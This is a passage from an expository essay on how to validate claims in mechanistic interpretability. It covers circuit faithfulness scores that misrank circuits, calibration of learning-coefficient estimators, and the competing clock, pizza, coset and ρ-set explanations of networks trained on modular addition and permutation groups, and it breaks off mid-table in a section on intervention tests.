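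Held-out text from the same source can also share a confound with the original data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model and a set of texts in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word could represent either "male" or "doctor", and adding similar texts would not show which. That requires texts where the two properties differ, such as those with female doctors. They also cite a sparse autoencoder feature for refusal that researchers found in chat data but that failed to carry over to web text.

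Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a wider form of circularity, in which researchers present existing knowledge as a discovery. He estimates that it has affected more than three thousand studies in that field over a decade. He proposes building the known facts into a benchmark model and crediting a new hypothesis only with what it adds to that model. For a theory about a language model's vocabulary, the benchmark would include how often each token occurs.

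### Worse circuits with higher scores

In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that a circuit's faithfulness score is highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant choices about how researchers replace the rest of the network. Two 2026 studies measured how much this sensitivity affects researchers' conclusions.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the worse of two circuits of the same size can score higher on faithfulness. Four of their 14 tasks used circuits that earlier researchers had described in pretrained language models. Three of these circuits were in GPT-2 small, and one was in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation. The other ten tasks used small transformers built to contain a known circuit. For each task, Geng and colleagues replaced some of the existing circuit's components with others from outside it, from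 a single component up to 75 per cent of them. They made 30 edited circuits for most amounts of replacement.

They scored each circuit on 100 prompts by the KL divergence between its output probabilities and the full model's, which is zero when the two are identical. As a separate yardstick, they used 100 other prompts and counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. (For one task, completing a range of years, they counted valid answers instead.)

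Divergence from the full model and agreement with its top answer can rank circuits differently. Suppose the full model gives answer A a probability of 0.51 and answer B 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a divergence of only 0.0008 but picks the other answer. A circuit that gives them 0.90 and 0.10 picks the same answer as the model but has a divergence of 0.49.

Near-ties like this one can hardly explain the largest reversals. The table shows how often the worse circuit got the better score, broken down by what replaced the signals from outside the circuit. The brackets give the average loss on the yardstick in percentage points.

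| Replacement | Years task in GPT-2 small: two edited circuits | Built network, task 93: edited circuit against the known one |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 4.4% (1.2) | 1.1% (0.07) |
| Average activations | 6.2% (1.1) | 0% |
| Zeros | 53.4% (25.5) | 71.7% (61.3) |

In task 93, with zeros as the replacement, all 30 circuits that had lost about three quarters of their connections scored higher than the known circuit. On average, they agreed with the full model on 11 per cent of answers, compared with 99.9 per cent for the known circuit. KL divergence penalises confident mistakes heavily, so one possible explanation is that the zeros caused the known circuit to make such mistakes, while the damaged circuits gave vaguer answers.

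Part of the contrast in the table arises because the measure used to check the scores always replaced activations with those from other prompts. When the score used the same kind of replacement, the errors were much smaller. No edited circuit that outscored an existing one was then five or more points worse on the check, and only about 0.7 per cent of all pairs of edited circuits had a reversal that large. The large failures are therefore mostly a reason to avoid replacing activations with zeros or averages, although reversals occurred in all 14 tasks under every kind of replacement.

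Geng and colleagues found the same problem among circuits from four automated search methods. On the tasks with pretrained models, the score ranked the worse of two circuits higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, even with activations from other prompts. The average loss was between one and two points. Two other common scores also misranked circuits, so a different formula would not have solved the problem.

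They attribute the errors to *context distortion*, in which the replaced signals change the inputs to the circuit's own components, so those components compute something they would not compute in the intact model. To test this, they restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration made the better circuit score better, both on the prompts used to find that restoration and on new ones. They tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, so the result shows that a repair usually exists, but not how often an arbitrary restoration would help. The restored signals may also carry information that the circuit could not have computed itself.

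In nine of the ten built networks, circuits found by the search method EAP-IG agreed with the full model more often, on average, than the known circuit did. In the tenth, they tied at 100 per cent. EAP-IG produced 25 to 30 distinct circuits per task, so at most one per task could have been the known circuit. Geng and colleagues accept that matching behaviour does not establish the mechanism, and their results also show that the true circuit need not be the one that best matches the full model.

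### One model, thousands of defensible analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied a single task in GPT-2 small, completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The study varied seven analysis choices: the search objective, the kind of replacement, the source of the replacement activations, the score, the rule for circuit size, the wording of the prompts, and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. One search objective crashed, leaving 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule.

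A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or widely distributed. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1 per cent of the analyses, referred to early layers, and the next, from 28.5 per cent, referred to late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4 per cent of their combined connections.

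Agreeing on the score, which mattered more than the other choices, still left a disagreement rate of 59.4 per cent. Circuit size had a larger effect than any of these choices. Comparing only circuits of the same size, and only the layers they named, lowered the rate to 27.1 per cent, about what we would see if 84 per cent of analyses named one group of layers and 16 per cent named another. But this average includes thousands of very large circuits that all led to the same statement. When the statement still included size class, disagreement at each size up to 2,000 connections was between 34 and 58 per cent.

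The discovered circuits disagreed 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for random circuits of the same sizes, so they were not arbitrary. The results also depend on which analyses the size rule kept. It discarded between 63 and 78 per cent of the analyses for three of the scores but almost none for the fourth, which therefore made up 52 per cent of the final set. All of these results come from one task in one small model.

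Mahale proposes that an explanation should count as reliable enough to file with a regulator only if the most common statement covers a stated share of the defensible analyses. The observed share was 41.1 per cent, far below even the most lenient threshold of 80 per cent. A similar standard can apply to validation claims. If a theory predicts that a circuit will recover 90 per cent of a model's performance, the researcher should list the reasonable ways to compute that percentage and report how many give a value near 90. If only one does, the match depends at least as much on the ways of scoring as on the circuit.

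### Calibration against known values

Varying the analysis shows how much a result depends on the method, but not which version is right. To find that out, researchers need to *calibrate* the method by testing it on a network where they already know the true value.

One quantity with known values is the *local learning coefficient*, λ, which describes how freely a network's weights can change near a minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly as ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples with two weights. For a loss of w₁² + w₂², the settings within ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ = 1/4. Making ε 16 times smaller shrinks the area by a factor of 16 in the first case but only by about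 2 in the second, because many more changes to the weights leave the second loss almost unchanged.

In large networks, nobody can measure this volume directly, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. A program takes small random steps around the minimum, with a pull towards lower loss, and computes

estimate of λ = (n / log n) × (average loss at the sampled weights − loss at the minimum)

where n is the number of training examples. For w₁² + w₂², an ideal sampler finds an average excess loss of (log n)/n, so the estimate is 1, as it should be.

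Exact values of λ are available for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row with nothing in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the network's weights have a complicated geometry. For example, with one weight in each of two layers, doubling the first and halving the second leaves the output unchanged. In 2024 the mathematician Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the smallest λ among all the optimal weight settings of these networks. Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with the formula in networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement. They were also worried that using the training data twice, once to find the minimum and once to measure around it, might make the estimates inaccurate. Only a comparison with known values could settle this, and it showed that the estimates remained accurate.

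But the networks in that comparison had random weights, for which the smallest λ is only a lower bound on the true one, as Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local*. They constructed weight settings whose true λ they could calculate exactly and used them to test five sampling methods. The basic sampler, SGLD, was accurate at typical optimal settings but gave estimates that were too low at the settings with the most freedom. Two samplers that adapt their step sizes gave estimates that were too high at typical settings.

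In networks of about 10 million parameters, every sampler gave the correct λ on average at some step size, but many SGLD runs failed altogether at those same step sizes. The step size is therefore a free parameter of the measurement, and a researcher who already has a predicted λ could adjust it until the estimate matches. To avoid this, the researcher would need to fix the step size using networks whose λ is known.

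Comparing two samplers is a weaker check. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), SGLD and a slower traditional method gave similar estimates on artificial data. The agreement is reassuring about SGLD, but both methods use the same formula for λ, so an error in the formula would affect both estimates.

Testing methods that find circuits requires a different kind of known answer. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits, including the ten that Geng and colleagues used. Most of the 86 start as a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. A compiler called Tracr turns each program into weights, and the researchers then train a new transformer to carry out the same computation with weights more like those that ordinary training produces. In their tests,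 the search method ACDC found the true circuits much more accurately than subnetwork probing did, but its accuracy did not differ statistically significantly from that of a gradient-based method. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends the approach from finding components to explaining them, and provides 84 circuits with the role of each of their 163 components.

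Geng and colleagues worked with connections, whereas the benchmark evaluates whole components, so even a known circuit has to be converted carefully from one to the other. For one task, copying the published list gave 30 connections, but keeping every output of the circuit's components required 587. A search method could look wrong only because the researcher treated the shorter list as the correct answer.

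### What calibration says about large models

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which cannot find the right circuit in their small networks will not give faithful results in large language models, a reasonable presumption because the small networks are easier cases. For the same reason, success in the small networks is weaker evidence that a method will work in large models than failure is that it won't. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is still no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, so nobody can check directly whether a method's accuracy on small networks carries over.

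Some evidence suggests that the error rate in built networks does not carry over fully to pretrained models. For circuits from automated search, with activations from other prompts as the replacement, Geng and colleagues found that the worse circuit scored higher in 18.0 per cent of pairs in the pretrained models and 8.7 per cent in the built ones. The tasks and candidate circuits also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ordinary training. Still, applying the error rate from the built networks to GPT-2 small would have underestimated the number of errors by about half.

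Deep linear networks have a similar limitation. Their λ is always half the number of independent directions in which a change to the weights moves the network away from the optimal settings. In other networks, λ can be lower than this but not higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore caution that deep linear networks do not include every kind of freedom that a sampler might encounter elsewhere. Lau and colleagues could not calibrate their estimates for ResNet18, an image-recognition network, and relied on comparisons between versions of it that differed in one training setting. Such comparisons can support a prediction that λ will fall when the learning rate rises, provided the error stays about the same across the versions, but they are not enough to support a prediction of λ's value.

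Some warning signs still apply when the true λ is unknown. In any network, the true λ is at most half the number of weights, so a larger estimate must be wrong. When the step size is too large, the RMSPropSGLD sampler returns estimates far above that limit or fails to return a number. Hitchcock and Hoogland also saw such failures in a four-layer language model, where SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious sign of trouble. For a language model with no known answer, a sampler that fails visibly is safer, because a plausible wrong value might happen to match the prediction.

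## Different mechanisms that predict the same result, and proofs that separate them

Even a well-calibrated measurement cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that predict the same value. For example, several derivations predict a width exponent of 1. Such cases lack *identifiability*, which requires that the available evidence fit only one of the candidate explanations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* formally defines identifiability. A researcher specifies which questions about the network an explanation must answer, which explanations she will consider, and how she measures error. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest average error, apart from differences she has chosen to ignore, such as a rotation of the axes. Identifiability therefore depends on the questions as well as the network. If two explanations answer every question correctly, removing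 questions cannot separate them.

### Too many descriptions or too many pathways

Suppose a unit receives only the inputs 0 and 1, and outputs 0 for 0 and 1 for 1. It could be copying its input or squaring it. This is *underspecification*, where many descriptions fit the same data. The usual remedy is to allow only certain descriptions, such as linear ones, but here an input of 2 would also distinguish copying from squaring.

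In *overdetermination*, several pathways inside the network are each enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose five units all copy the input, and the output is the largest of the five. Any non-empty set of these units reproduces the output when the others are set to zero, so an exhaustive search would find 31 perfectly faithful circuits. Five of these are tied for smallest, and no preference for simplicity can choose among them because swapping any two units leaves the network unchanged. A researcher who ablated one unit at a time would see no effect and might conclude that none of them mattered. She would have to ablate them in combination to learn that they are redundant.

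Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched toy networks exhaustively for explanations. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even for random networks. Many incompatible circuits remained after they required each circuit to be faithful and minimal. Richer tests helped only partly. An interchange intervention, for example, uses activation patching to check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts, but incompatible algorithms can both score highly on this test.

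### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add this way with 59 numbers instead of 12. In the two networks they examined most closely, training had arranged the numbers around circles. A network can compute the sum from such a circle in at least two ways.

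The *clock* algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. This requires identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, so the network has to multiply a quantity from one input by one from the other. The *pizza* algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint. Absolute values are enough for that, and are easy to build from units that set negative numbers to zero.

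If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest at c = a + b, unless the extra factor in the pizza algorithm's score is zero. On a 12-hour clock, w is 30 degrees, and 1 + 1, 3 + 11 and 10 + 4 all equal 2. The clock algorithm gives the answer 2 a score of 1 for all three sums. The pizza algorithm gives it scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, respectively. It fails on 10 + 4 because 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on the line for every possible answer.

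Checking whether the correct answer's score depends on the difference a − b therefore separates the two algorithms. Zhong and colleagues took the average spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference and divided it by the spread over all pairs. This ratio was 0.17 in a transformer with constant attention, which points to the pizza algorithm, and 0.85 in a standard transformer, which fits the clock. They also compared how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two inputs. The responses were 99 per cent similar in the first network and 33 per cent similar in the second. The clock algorithm generally gives different responses for the two inputs, so the 99 per cent figure is evidence against it in the first network.

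When Zhong and colleagues restricted the first network to one circle at a time, the clock formula explained about 75 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, and the pizza formula explained more than 99 per cent. Someone who knew only the clock algorithm could easily have attributed the remaining variance to noise. The restriction also confirmed the predicted weakness. With one circle, the network was right on 32.8 per cent of sums, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, it reached 91.4 per cent, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

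### Multiplying permutations

The clock numbers are an example of a *group*, a set in which any two elements combine to give another element of the set. Bracketing a longer product differently doesn't change the result, one element (the identity) leaves the others unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The six permutations of three things form a group called S3. Here 231 means the permutation that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and ab means "first b, then a". If a is 213 and b is 132, then ab is 231 but ba is 312, so the order matters.

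Researchers have argued about how networks learn S5, the group of 120 permutations of five things. The network receives two permutations, a and b, and scores each of the 120 possible products. There are 14,400 ordered pairs of inputs, few enough to test them all. These networks have a single hidden layer, in which each unit adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b and replaces a negative sum with zero.

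Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks multiply matrices. A *representation* assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For the numbers on a clock, the matrices can be rotations, and the proposal then reduces to the clock algorithm. It has three steps:

1. The network turns the inputs into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
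3. The output layer gives each candidate c a score equal to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹.

When c = ab, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. Two representations of S5 are important here. Both are *irreducible*, meaning they do not split into smaller ones. The sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices, and its trace is the number of elements a permutation leaves in place, minus 1.

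Chughtai and colleagues analysed one network in detail and offered four kinds of evidence. The network's scores had correlations of 0.509 with the sign trace and 0.767 with the standard trace. Because the two traces are uncorrelated, the squares of these correlations can be added, so together the traces explained about 85 per cent of the variance. The input weights used only 17 of 120 possible directions (16 for the entries of the standard matrices and one for the sign). They recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden layer with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. When they removed the directions for the standard ρ(ab), the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from giving all 120 answers equal probability. Removing only the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference. They found similar patterns in networks trained on six other groups, although networks with different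 random starting weights used different sets of representations.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. They started from a *subgroup*, a smaller group inside the larger one, such as the 24 permutations in S5 that leave 5 in place. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a *coset*. The cosets of this subgroup divide the 120 permutations into five sets of 24, according to where they send 5.

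In one of their examples, a hidden unit tests whether the product ab sends 5 to 1. The permutation b acts first and sends 5 to some number k, and a sends some number l to 1, so the product sends 5 to 1 exactly when k = l.

| Number (l for a, k for b) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution from a | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Contribution from b | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero when k = l and nonzero otherwise. A positive sum activates the unit, which is evidence that the product does not send 5 to 1. A negative sum leaves the unit inactive, so the network needs other units with reversed signs to cover those cases. S5 has 25 tests of this form, and their results together identify the product.

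Stander and colleagues studied 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6. They found that more than 99 per cent of the hidden units were organised around the cosets of some subgroup, most of them almost perfectly. When the researchers removed the other units, 126 of the 128 S5 networks were as accurate as before.

### What each account predicts

The group S3 shows why the scores do not distinguish the two accounts. For the product ab = 231 from above, the table gives each candidate c two scores. One counts the cosets that c shares with 231, which is the number of things both permutations send to the same place. The other is the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c)⁻¹ in the two-dimensional representation.

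| Candidate c | Shared cosets | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 231 | 3 | 2 |
| 213 | 1 | 0 |
| 132 | 1 | 0 |
| 321 | 1 | 0 |
| 123 | 0 | −1 |
| 312 | 0 | −1 |

The columns differ by 1, and the same is true of the standard representation of S5. The network's scores therefore correlate equally with both columns, however many networks a researcher tests. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between shared cosets and traces. They also pointed out that functions constant on the cosets of a subgroup use only certain representations, so both accounts predict that a few representations will dominate the weights and that removing them will ruin the network's performance.

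Some observations favour the coset account. Matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect hidden units whose inputs are constant on cosets. The loss also fell when Stander and colleagues replaced the hidden units' rule, "set negative sums to zero", with "take the absolute value". This is expected if the units test whether a sum is zero, but matrix multiplication does not predict it. The output weights of units for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with about zero for units for different but related subgroups. These results don't contradict the representation account, which didn't specify how the hidden layer carries out the multiplication.

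The recovered matrices are harder to interpret because Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation. The tiny recovery error may also be weaker evidence than it seems. If a researcher keeps only the part of each unit's activity that is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab), 16 independent sums are enough to solve for the 16 entries, whatever procedure produced the sums.

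### A circuit that fits both accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that both earlier accounts had missed. They looked for ρ-sets, their term for sets of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. For the standard representation of S5, the smallest ρ-set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has one or more hidden units for each ordered pair of vectors in the set.

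In this case, their formula can be written without matrices. Give the numbers 1 to 5 the values v(1) to v(5). The unit for the pair (i, j) computes

max(0, v(a⁻¹(i)) − v(b(j)))

The unit in the coset example has i = 1, j = 5 and the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. An active unit lowers the scores of candidates that send j to i, relative to the others. Adding up all 25 units gives each candidate c a total penalty of

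max(0, v(a⁻¹(c(1))) − v(b(1))) + … + max(0, v(a⁻¹(c(5))) − v(b(5)))

apart from a constant and an overall scale. If c = ab, then a⁻¹(c(j)) is b(j), so every term is zero. For any other candidate, at least one difference is not zero if the five values are all different. The differences always add up to zero, because both sides run through the same five values, so at least one of them must be positive. The correct answer therefore always has the smallest penalty.

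In the S3 example with values 1, 0 and −1, the penalties are 0 for 231, 1 for 213 and 132, and 2 for the other three. The circuit ranks the wrong answers a little differently from the trace, because it penalizes 321 more than 213 while the trace gives them the same score. This difference could explain some of the variance that the traces did not.

Wu and colleagues proved that if a unit's input uses a single irreducible representation and is constant on cosets, it must have the form their account requires. Both earlier teams had therefore found real properties of individual units, but neither had fully described how the units combine. For example, the coset account requires certain sums to be zero but sets no minimum magnitude for the others, and a network in which the others were all tiny would perform badly.

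The new account also explained an older puzzle about S5, which has two four-dimensional representations. Networks learn one of them, the standard representation, much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors, so a circuit needs 25 units, while the smallest for the other has ten, so a circuit needs 100. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set matches the order of how often networks learn them, but ranking them by dimension does not. Wu and colleagues knew the frequencies beforehand, but they did not adjust anything to fit them.

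### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations using *compact proofs*, a method that Gross and others had introduced earlier in 2024. A researcher turns an explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. This minimum must hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can lower it but never raise it above the true accuracy.

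The program works in four steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each pair of inputs, it calculates a lower limit on the idealised network's margin, which is the gap between the score of the correct answer and the best score of a wrong one.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores could reduce that gap.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

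Suppose the idealised margin is 10 for every pair. If the reduction is at most 4 for a given pair, the real network's margin is at least 6, so its answer must be correct. If the reduction is below 10 for 13,680 of the 14,400 pairs, the program guarantees an accuracy of at least 95 per cent.

Running the network on every pair of inputs always gives a perfect bound but requires no understanding of the network, and a bound of 0 per cent requires no computation. The test of an explanation is therefore whether it gives a tight bound with less computation than checking every pair. The ρ-set account reduces the computation because its scores depend on the inputs a and b and the candidate c only through the combination a⁻¹cb⁻¹. The idealised network treats every pair of inputs the same way, so checking one pair is enough. Bounding the difference between the idealised and real networks still takes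 some computation, but the total grows with the square of the group's size instead of its cube.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and tried both explanations on each. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | – |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks with no known departure from the account | 91.7% | – |

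The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0 per cent for every network. The ρ-set explanation gave a guarantee of nearly 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 per cent for the rest. Its guarantee was at least 95 per cent for 45 networks.

A bound of 0 per cent means that the program could not use the explanation to rule out an error on any pair, even though checking every pair showed that the networks made no errors. The coset program did build idealised networks that gave the correct answers the highest scores. But the explanation leaves many weights unspecified, and the program had to assume the worst about all of them, so the possible reduction was larger than the margin. Wu and colleagues say that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. Turning an informal explanation into a program also requires judgement, and a more skilful translation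 might get a better bound from cosets.

The failures of the ρ-set program were more informative because they led Wu and colleagues to re-examine those networks. They found that 45 of the 100 networks departed from their account. Some used different values v in different units, and others had no units for some of the pairs (i, j). All 100 networks still had the properties that the two earlier accounts describe, so those properties do not show which circuit a network has learned.

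Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation with interventions. They correctly predicted that reversing the signs of both inputs to the hidden units would leave accuracy intact and that reversing only one would destroy it. But Wu and colleagues found results in the same direction on a network for which the coset explanation could not be correct, so the interventions did not show that the explanation was right. A failed prediction would have been strong evidence against the explanation, but the successful ones were much weaker evidence for it. With compact proofs, a tight bound that takes little compute to verify is strong evidence for an explanation, while a poor bound is only weak evidence against it. Even a tight bound does not rule out another explanation that gives an equally good one.

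Later work has mostly accepted the combined account and studied why training leads to it. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two views and finds essentially the same structure in its own construction. It extends the task to products of more than two elements in any finite group, and analyses how the representations emerge when training starts from very small weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also studies whether training discovers the irreducible representations of an arbitrary finite group. Theorems about training can explain why such circuits are common, but a researcher would still have to check whether a particular trained network contains one.

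Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *Evaluating Explanations* that nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds for much larger networks with a lot of superposition. The Alignment Research Center, which had supported the work on compact proofs, doubts that such bounds are possible. A proof has to bound the worst case for every way that parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Proving that there is no hidden structure is hard in general. For instance, nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed, although there is no reason to expect otherwise.

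### Charging an explanation for its own length

ARC's alternative is to assume that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and to revise the estimate when someone finds more. It calls the result a *heuristic explanation*. Jacob Hilton described a way to score such explanations in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published in June 2024:

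total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. A coincidence with a probability of one half adds one bit, and one with a probability of one quarter adds two. The first term adds bits for every feature of the explanation that could have been different, including its free parameters, and the second adds bits for what the explanation leaves to chance.

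Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations. Without an explanation, each TRUE counts as one bit of coincidence.

| Explanation | Its own cost | Left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
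| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an OR reduces the surprise of each TRUE from 1 bit to 0.415 bits. The explanation in the last row removes the remaining surprise, because the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half and "X or not X" is always true. Hilton had built the circuit that way, with 7 random choices of gate and 14 of whether to insert a NOT, so he had good reason to think that no explanation could be much shorter.

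The second row shows how surprise accounting differs from a compact proof. Knowing only that the last gate is an OR guarantees nothing about any input, so a proof from that fact alone would give a bound of 0 per cent, but surprise accounting gives it credit for almost 149 bits. An incomplete explanation, such as the coset account, could therefore get some credit. But in the third row, finding the pattern of NOT gates improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, even though the pattern is a large part of the correct explanation. A researcher who stopped there might think the pattern unimportant.

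The method also measures the length of an explanation that merely lists the answers. If each of the 14,400 products in S5 could have been any of 120 permutations, each takes about 6.9 bits to specify, and the full list takes about 99,000 bits. The list is a poor explanation if a short description of a circuit gives the same answers, but if a network has memorised unrelated facts, there may be no shorter explanation, and ARC accepts the list as good enough.

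The score is more flexible than a proved bound but less certain, because a heuristic estimate can turn out to be wrong when someone points out more structure. The length of an explanation also depends on the language it is written in, and researchers haven't agreed on a language for large networks. ARC's more recent theoretical work concerns networks with random weights. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's research, describes a conjecture that a method using a network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling.

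### Choosing among the explanations that remain

One way to choose between mechanisms that predict the same result is to borrow criteria from philosophers of science, who have long had to choose between theories that fit the same observations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin with the dispute over group multiplication and ask what would have been a good reason to prefer one account. They list explanatory virtues, which are properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true. The most important for choosing between explanations are simplicity, success with new data, and being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers its score, which is the log probability it assigns to the data, minus its complexity.

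Some criterion of this kind is unavoidable. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that every network has a trivial explanation, a record of every calculation it performs on an input. The record is completely faithful and even amounts to a formal proof of the output, but it is too long to be useful.

But simplicity has several meanings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder's explanation by how few dictionary elements are active, but judging it by description length gives a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary. For the networks trained on S5, the obvious measure was misleading. Chughtai and colleagues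 expected networks to favour representations with fewer dimensions, but the number of hidden units a circuit needs seems to have mattered instead. Choosing that measure in advance would have required knowing a good deal about the mechanism.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, compare explanations by description length but do not let brevity compensate for inaccuracy. A neural network's weights are fully known, so a researcher doesn't have to trade accuracy against brevity, as a scientist with noisy data does. She can fix how much error she will accept and then look for the shortest explanation within that limit. The paper applies the limit to each part of the network separately, because an explanation can reproduce the outputs and still be wrong about how the network computes them. Limiting the error in each part would exclude the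 clock algorithm as an account of a pizza network. It would not help with the five identical units, where the rival explanations are equally short and equally accurate.

Realists about algorithms hold that a network implements one particular procedure, whether or not anyone can tell which. Clock and pizza networks make this view attractive, since they reach the same answers by different procedures that leave measurable traces. But with a flexible enough translation between network and algorithm, researchers can match a network with almost any algorithm, including ones that seem absurd to attribute to it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) traces this sense of absurdity to ideas about good explanation. For example, if people have learned a general rule for comparing pairs of shapes, they should also succeed when arrows replace some of the shapes. A translation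 tailored to the cases already seen doesn't predict this. Realists also still need identifiability because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, finding the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out.

That paper takes the pragmatic view that explanations are models people use to predict and control a system, and that different purposes may call for different explanations. Even so, once a researcher has fixed the questions, the admissible explanations and the measure of error, it is a matter of fact which explanation does best. If several do equally well, she should report all of them, not only the one her method happened to return.

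Ordinary arithmetic is enough to predict what a modular-addition network will answer, but someone who plans to remove part of the network needs to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, because only the pizza algorithm implies that particular sums will then fail. Researchers who claim to have validated a mechanism should therefore name the rival mechanisms they considered and a measurement on which those mechanisms differ. Without such a measurement, the matching number supports only what the surviving mechanisms have in common.

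## Changing the proposed cause to see whether the number follows

Mechanisms that predict the same value for an unmodified network often predict different values once someone changes the network. In an intervention test, the researcher names the mechanism's proposed cause, derives how the metric should respond when that cause changes, and then changes it. According to Hu and colleagues, the derivation should specify where and when the effect will appear and which quantities should stay roughly the same.

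### A prediction for several settings

The researcher with the 51,200-item vocabulary believes that overlap between arrows causes some of her model's mistakes. Suppose that, in her theory, the loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the mean squared overlap. She keeps the width at 512 and retrains the model with a penalty that pushes the arrows closer together. The loss is 3.10 at the usual overlap of 0.002 and 3.20 at 0.004. She uses both measurements to fit the constant (3.00) and the multiple (50), so she needs measurements at higher overlaps to test the theory.

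| Mean squared overlap | Loss if her theory is right | Loss if it depends on the square of this overlap | Loss if overlap has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| 0.004 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.10 |
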